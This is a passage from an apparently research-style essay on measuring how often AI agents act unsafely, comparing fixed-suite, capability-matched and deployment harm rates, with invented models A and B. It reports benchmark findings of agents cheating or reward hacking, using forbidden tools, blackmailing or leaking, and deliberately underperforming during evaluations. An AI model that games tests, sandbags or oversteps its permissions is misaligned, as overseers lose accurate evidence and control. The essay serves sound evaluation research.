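Capability can also change the way in which a model fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

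error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. As its errors become more random, the figure approaches 1.

Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and sampled at least 30 answers to each question. They estimated a question's difficulty from how long the largest model reasoned about it. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and the errors they still made on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random as those of smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy.

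Error-incoherence measures something different from a harm rate. Suppose an agent fails a task with a single pass-or-fail test in a fraction p of its runs. The bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the sum of the two, is 1 − p. An agent that fails nine runs in ten has an incoherence of 10%, whether it made harmless mistakes in those runs or deleted someone's files. If testers found tasks that each agent passed exactly half the time, every agent would have an incoherence of 50%, even if one had a harm rate of 0% and another 50%.

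The study still gives reason not to extend a trend from easy tasks to hard ones, because the effect of model size differed between them. Hägele and colleagues expect capable models to fail on complex tasks in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models whose training rewarded the wrong thing, where consistent errors could dominate. Reward hacking may be an example, since a model could cheat more consistently while its honest mistakes became more random.

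### From the 2024 benchmarks to agents

Researchers documented the link between safety scores and capability before most agent tests existed. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with a capability score that combined 12 ordinary benchmarks. Capability correlated at 0.82 with scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognize everyday moral considerations, and at 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a developer presents gains in general ability as progress on safety.

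Tests of behavior gave the opposite result. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.50 on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that reward unethical behavior, and −0.67 on a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer. Ren and colleagues suggested that knowledge and propensity might relate to capability differently, but warned against assuming this without measuring it.

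Wang and colleagues later examined a similar question in models released in 2024 and 2025. Their capability measure, based on two knowledge tests, correlated at 0.60 with agents' success at customer service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 in 21 models, but only −0.16 after they expanded the group to 40. Chance could explain the change and much of the original trend.

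They found an even clearer warning about small samples when they compared two safety benchmarks. The correlation was −0.64 across their first seven models but 0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *CLAWSBENCH* has six models, *SpecBench* eight, *EvilGenie* ten and *PropensityBench* 12, so any trend in them could easily change with a different selection of models. Small task sets cause a similar problem. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), the most capable model scored 51.3 out of 100 for safety and the safest model scored 59.5, but the safety test had only 12 cases.

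AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, also counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, got the best safety score on it.

### Other reasons for the disagreement

The published results could disagree even if every tester had matched difficulty perfectly, because they measure different kinds of harm. In Thaman's tests, o3 cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in *PropensityBench* o3 used forbidden tools far less often than Gemini did. A ranking of models by cheating may therefore be almost no help in predicting how likely they are to use a dangerous tool.

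Small changes to the task can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the warnings about the tool were the same. When the name sounded harmful, the model's rate was 4.3% in biological scenarios and 31.3% in cybersecurity scenarios. Stronger models might look safer in *EvilGenie* but not in *CLAWSBENCH* simply because programming contests and office work tempt agents in different ways.

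Training is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because developers usually change it at the same time as capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on who had made them. When calculated separately for each developer, the correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. *PropensityBench* shows the same inconsistency between related models. Llama 3.1 70B used forbidden tools less often than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (55.4% versus 66.5%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro used them more often than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% versus 68.0%).

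A matched test could show that one model does less harm than another when each is at the limit of its ability. That is enough for choosing between them, but the test would not remove the effect of training. To learn whether capability itself makes models safer, researchers would need to compare models that have had the same safety training but differ in size or amount of training.

### What a matched test could change

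The table sorts the comparisons by what they measured and by how safety varied with capability. It omits error-incoherence because error-incoherence does not measure safety.

| What the study measured | Stronger models looked safer | No clear relation | Stronger models looked less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on a shared suite | Gabor and colleagues (Anthropic reasoning models) | Li and colleagues | *SABER* (two DeepSeek models) |
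| Gap between visible and hidden tests | Zhao and colleagues | None | None |
| Harm after leaving out failed or irrelevant actions | *LPS-Bench*; *SABER*, recalculated | Tang and colleagues | None |
| Harm with no honest way to succeed | *AURA-Eval* | Sehwag and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
| Harm at each model's own 50% frontier | None | None | None |
| Scores on broader safety benchmarks | Ren and colleagues (knowledge) | Wang and colleagues | Ren and colleagues (behavior) |

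Some conclusions would hold even if models were matched on honest success. The large differences between models in *PropensityBench* would remain, because the test already matches the models at zero honest success. The finding that capability is a poor guide to propensity in that setting would also remain. Harder tasks do not always change a ranking either, since the models Thaman tested kept almost the same order on the standard and hard variants. If a stronger model cheats less on a fixed set of tasks that resembles a buyer's work, the buyer can rely on that result regardless of how the model behaves at its own difficulty limit.

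Conclusions about propensity drawn from a fixed set of tasks could reverse if models were compared at their own difficulty limits. The conclusion that Anthropic's newer reasoning models are less inclined to cheat is the most vulnerable, because the evidence comes mostly from problems that those models increasingly solve. The claim that stronger models hack less in *SpecBench* could also reverse if testers counted deliberate exploits on tasks of matched difficulty. A finding that the stronger model behaves worse is usually harder to overturn, but the DeepSeek comparison is an exception because the weaker model was often unable to act.

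The published data are not enough to determine whether Opus or Flash-Lite would do more harm at its own frontier, or whether more capable agents in general are safer on tasks where they succeed honestly half the time. Results from tasks with a success rate of zero are a poor substitute, because an agent may behave very differently when honest work can succeed.

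## Which rate supports which safety claim, and how to report both

"This agent is safe" can stand for several narrower claims, and each one needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Users will see an unsafe action in fewer than X% of runs | The deployment harm rate |
| The new model is less inclined to act unsafely than the last one | Matched rates, or both models' whole harm curves |
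| The new model is no worse on the tasks we already test | Fixed-suite rates |
| The agent will not do anything catastrophic | Limits on what the agent can reach, and evidence that staff can undo its mistakes |

None of the three harm rates can rule out a catastrophe. A few thousand runs can easily miss a rare disaster. A harm rate also measures only the probability of harm, not its severity, so it counts a deleted draft the same as a deleted database. The international guide for safety standards defines risk by both, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

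Developers sometimes state which claim their tests can support. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the goal was to explore propensities "rather than conducting full threat modeling or estimating real-world likelihoods". It had made the test environments difficult on purpose and warned against treating the results as directly representative of real-world misbehavior. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic said it wanted to know what the models might try if they had the opportunity, not how often the opportunity would arise or whether the attempt would succeed. A buyer therefore can't use these results to predict how often an agent will do harm at work.

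The tests also compared propensities imperfectly. In one test, people had searched for prompts that made particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to other models. OpenAI cautioned that this was not a strict like-for-like comparison, because the other models could have weaknesses that nobody had searched for.

### A short safety case

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its internal software and expects to run it 10,000 times a month. Its safety case could be:

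1. The agent will act unsafely in fewer than 6% of runs.
2. Staff can find and undo any unsafe action within a day, because the agent works on copies and cannot reach live systems or backups.
3. The company can afford 600 such repairs a month.
4. The agent is therefore safe enough for this use.

The argument has the same structure as part of a longer one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which is about an agent that does research inside an AI company. Two of the paper's main claims are that the agent's error rate will stay below a stated limit in deployment, and that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

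Suppose the company is choosing between the invented models A and B, knows their harm rates exactly, and has work that matches the invented suite. B would act unsafely in 2.9% of runs, so step 1 holds for B. A would do so in 7.0%, so step 1 fails for A. Using the wrong rate can break the argument in three ways:

- The company keeps citing B's fixed-suite rate of 2.9% after a third of its work has moved to the harder tasks. B's real rate is now 6.6%, or 660 repairs a month.
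- The company uses B's matched rate of 10% and rejects B, although B would meet the limit on the company's current work.
- The company uses A's matched rate of 5% and approves A. But most of the company's tasks are beyond A's frontier, so A acts unsafely in 7.0% of runs.

The tasks at a weak model's frontier can be easier than the ones its users bring, so its matched rate may not be a worst case, even though it comes from tasks that are hard for that model.

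Step 2 depends on how severe the harm is, so no harm rate can support it. At 2.9%, B would act unsafely 290 times a month. If B had access to live systems and one in 1,000 of its unsafe actions destroyed something irreplaceable, the company should expect three or four such losses a year. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in a high-stakes setting, where even a few errors can do great harm. They also assume every remaining error has the worst possible result, because they cannot tell in advance which errors will be harmless.

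The company can support step 2 by restricting the agent's permissions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues for enforcing least privilege outside the model: giving an agent only the authority its task requires and blocking any other action it attempts. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete it by ordinary means, even if it has a strong propensity to take shortcuts. Test runs could still show whether the agent looks for ways around the block.

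The 6% limit is based on the 600 repairs the company can afford. Developers' own limits are often vaguer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it urged several of these companies to adopt measurable thresholds tied to risk.

### Propensity in the EU code and in safety-case templates

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate propensities as well as capabilities and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The propensities it lists include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. The chapter doesn't set a difficulty level for the tests or include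 a method for separating propensity from ability.

Capability matters more than propensity when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must define their risk tiers by capability and may also include propensity.

A developer can release a model without independent outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one, and the rules for this have a similar imbalance between capability and propensity. The new model must score no higher than the approved one on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. For propensity, the developer only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer must also allow a safety margin for missing information, but doesn't have to compare the two models' harm rates.

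A fixed suite could fill much of this gap with little extra effort. Two equally capable models will probably have similar honest success rates on a shared suite, so a difference in their harm rates would mostly reflect propensity.

Developers who sign the code must also describe how they expect people to use a model, and they must update their report if the model's use changes materially. Those descriptions could supply the task weights for a deployment rate, although the code doesn't call for one.

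*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that claims that a system is "no worse than" some baseline often lack a numerical threshold and leave unclear whether anyone has shown that the baseline is safe. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release. The paper's templates require developers to name the comparator and threshold, state quality criteria for the evidence, and list the events that would trigger a new assessment.

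A developer could meet all of these requirements and still mislead readers. It could name A as the comparator, set the threshold at A's harm rate and report that B's rate is lower, without saying that both rates came from tasks that are easy for B. The templates should therefore also require the estimand, including how difficult the tasks are for each model.

The omission will matter more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will argue that a model can't cause serious harm, and later ones that a capable model won't. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a safety case can't yet rely mainly on arguments about a model's intentions, and tests of those intentions must represent the situations the model will meet in deployment.

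### A joint report for models A and B

A developer can support several claims with one set of runs if it reports:

- the harm rate at each difficulty level, with a margin of error, for each kind of unsafe action
- the honest success rate and total completion rate at each level
- the matched rate at a success level chosen before the test
- the expected share of use at each level, where those shares come from, and the resulting deployment rate
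- the scaffold, instructions, permissions and reasoning setting
- the safety claim, and the result that would have led the developer to withdraw it

Developers often leave out the last item. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, and often did not say what result would change their minds. The reports it reviewed were about dangerous capabilities, but the same omission would weaken a claim about propensity.

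Experimental evidence supports reporting each kind of unsafe action separately and stating the reasoning setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and then asked them questions about safety. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although the models had become more self-interested and less accepting of human oversight. One model that could reason before answering behaved like a model trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, even if three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but its behavior worsened steadily with the harmful share when reasoning was off. Kaplan tested chat answers rather than agents' actions, but developers often change an agent's reasoning setting too, to save time or money.

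The table adds 95% confidence intervals to the harm curves for A and B. The intervals are calculated for 500 independent runs per level, with results that match the invented formulas exactly.

| Difficulty | A: honest success | A: harm | B: honest success | B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% (3.4–7.3) | 95.3% | 0.9% (0.4–2.2) |
| 1 | 26.9% | 7.3% (5.3–9.9) | 88.1% | 2.4% (1.4–4.1) |
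| 2 | 11.9% | 8.8% (6.6–11.6) | 73.1% | 5.4% (3.7–7.7) |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.5% (7.3–12.4) | 50.0% | 10.0% (7.7–12.9) |
| 4 | 1.8% | 9.8% (7.5–12.7) | 26.9% | 14.6% (11.8–18.0) |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.9% (7.6–12.9) | 11.9% | 17.6% (14.5–21.2) |

Suppose A's users divide their work evenly among difficulties 0, 1 and 2. The developer expects B's users to do two-thirds of their work at those levels and one-third at difficulties 3, 4 and 5, again evenly divided. All three rates can be calculated from the same runs.

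| Rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite (difficulties 0, 1 and 2) | 7.0% (5.7–8.3) | 2.9% (2.1–3.7) |
| Matched at 50% honest success | 5.0% (3.4–7.3) | 10.0% (7.7–12.9) |
| Expected deployment | 7.0% (5.7–8.3) | 6.6% (5.8–7.4) |

B is clearly safer on the suite, A is clearly less inclined to act unsafely at its own frontier, and the two are too close to tell apart in expected use. A company with the 6% limit couldn't approve B for the expected mix of work, but it could approve B for tasks up to difficulty 2, where the top of the range is 3.7%.

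The ranges cover only chance variation in the test runs. The task weights are forecasts, and an error in them can matter more than that variation. If half of B's work moved to the harder tasks instead of a third, its deployment rate would be 8.5%, well outside the range in the table. Feakins and colleagues fault AI safety cases for rarely treating safety as something to manage throughout a system's life, and the same criticism would apply to a deployment rate that kept its original weights for years.

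The developer could add matched rates at other success levels, but it should leave blank any that the tests didn't cover. For example, the rate for Model A at 80% honest success should be blank, because A reaches that level only on tasks easier than difficulty 0, and the tester ran none of those.

### How many runs it takes

If 300 independent runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 runs without harm about 5% of the time. This upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so a tester needs about 30,000 runs without harm to show that a rate is below one in 10,000. Sheahan and Carroll similarly calculate that a failure must have a rate of about three in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000 responses.

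Comparing two models takes more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A tester needs about 2,300 runs per model to tell a 1% harm rate from a 2% rate, but only about 200 to tell 10% from 20%. One model is twice as harmful as the other in both cases, so the same ratio takes far fewer runs to detect on tasks where harm is common. If harm rises with difficulty, tests at each model's own difficulty limit have this advantage over suites of easy tasks.

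Repeats of one scenario count for less than runs on new scenarios. If each scenario gets k runs and r is the correlation between the results of those runs, the equivalent number of independent runs is

total runs / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a tester runs 60 scenarios five times each and r is 0.5. The 300 runs give about as much information as 100 independent runs, so if none caused harm, the upper limit on the harm rate would be near 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. If all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the limit would be almost 5%. With r at 0.5 and five runs per scenario, distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 2% rate would take about 6,900 runs per model, spread over 1,380 scenarios.

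Corrections can be even larger on real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Kaplan recommends measuring this noise directly with a null test, in which the tester samples the same model twice and checks that the difference is close to zero. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but counted the six as one unit when calculating the margin of error. Kaplan also argues that a tester who finds no change should state how large a change the test could have missed. With 500 runs per model at one difficulty level, a developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate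 from 10% to 16%, but would miss a rise from 10% to 13% about two-thirds of the time.

On a fixed suite, both models attempt the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results halves the number of tasks needed, provided the results have equal variance. The tester can't do this in a matched comparison if the models attempt different tasks.

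### Objections to reporting both rates

The joint report for A and B takes 3,000 runs per model, some of them on tasks that would take a skilled person days. But the developer can use each run for more than one rate and skip levels that don't bear on its claim. A developer that claims only that a new model is no worse on known tasks needs only the fixed suite. Building tasks at a strong model's frontier costs more than the runs, and better statistics can't remove that cost. A developer that cannot afford those tasks should publish the harm curve up to the hardest level it tested and limit its safety claim to that range.

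Trends are harder to follow when the frontier moves with every release. If a developer reported only matched rates, readers could see that the rate rose from 5% for A to 10% for B, but not that B did less harm than A on A's old tasks. Results on the fixed suite show that difference. The developer can also test each model one or two levels beyond its frontier before retiring it, so that there is a baseline for the next model on harder tasks.

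Developers could also tune a model to the tested difficulty. If B's developer trained away unsafe actions only on tasks at difficulty 3, B's matched rate might fall from 10% to 5%. A full harm curve would probably show this, because B's rate would still be 5.4% at difficulty 2 and 14.6% at difficulty 4. Keeping the tasks private and changing the success level each year would make such tuning harder.

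A model that underperforms is harder to detect. If B gave up on about a third of the tasks it could solve at difficulty 2, its honest success rate there would fall to 50%. The tester would then treat difficulty 2 as B's frontier and report a matched rate of at most 5.4%. This would also hurt the developer by making B look less able than it is. An outside tester could check for underperformance by comparing B's honest success with its results on other capability tests. The European Commission's code already requires developers to minimize the risk of deliberate underperformance during evaluations.

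Private traffic is a more serious obstacle, because outsiders cannot check where a developer's task weights came from. But the weights are only a few percentages, so a developer can publish them without revealing anyone's conversations, and an auditor can check them against the private records. Instead of using the developer's weights, a buyer can group its own jobs by how long they take a skilled employee and apply each group's share to the published curve.

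Outsiders estimating failure rates from public conversations also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning from their automated judge raised the average forecasting error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Public chats were already a poor guide to agentic failures. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of agents' work that developers have checked against private traffic.

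Many readers want one number, so a headline should use the rate that fits the claim and name the tasks it came from. For B, a developer could write that the agent acted unsafely in 2.9% of runs on routine tasks and in 10% of runs on tasks that it solves honestly half the time. Averaging the fixed-suite and matched rates would give about 6.0% for A and 6.5% for B, which would make the models look nearly the same and wouldn't predict either model's behavior on any real mix of tasks.
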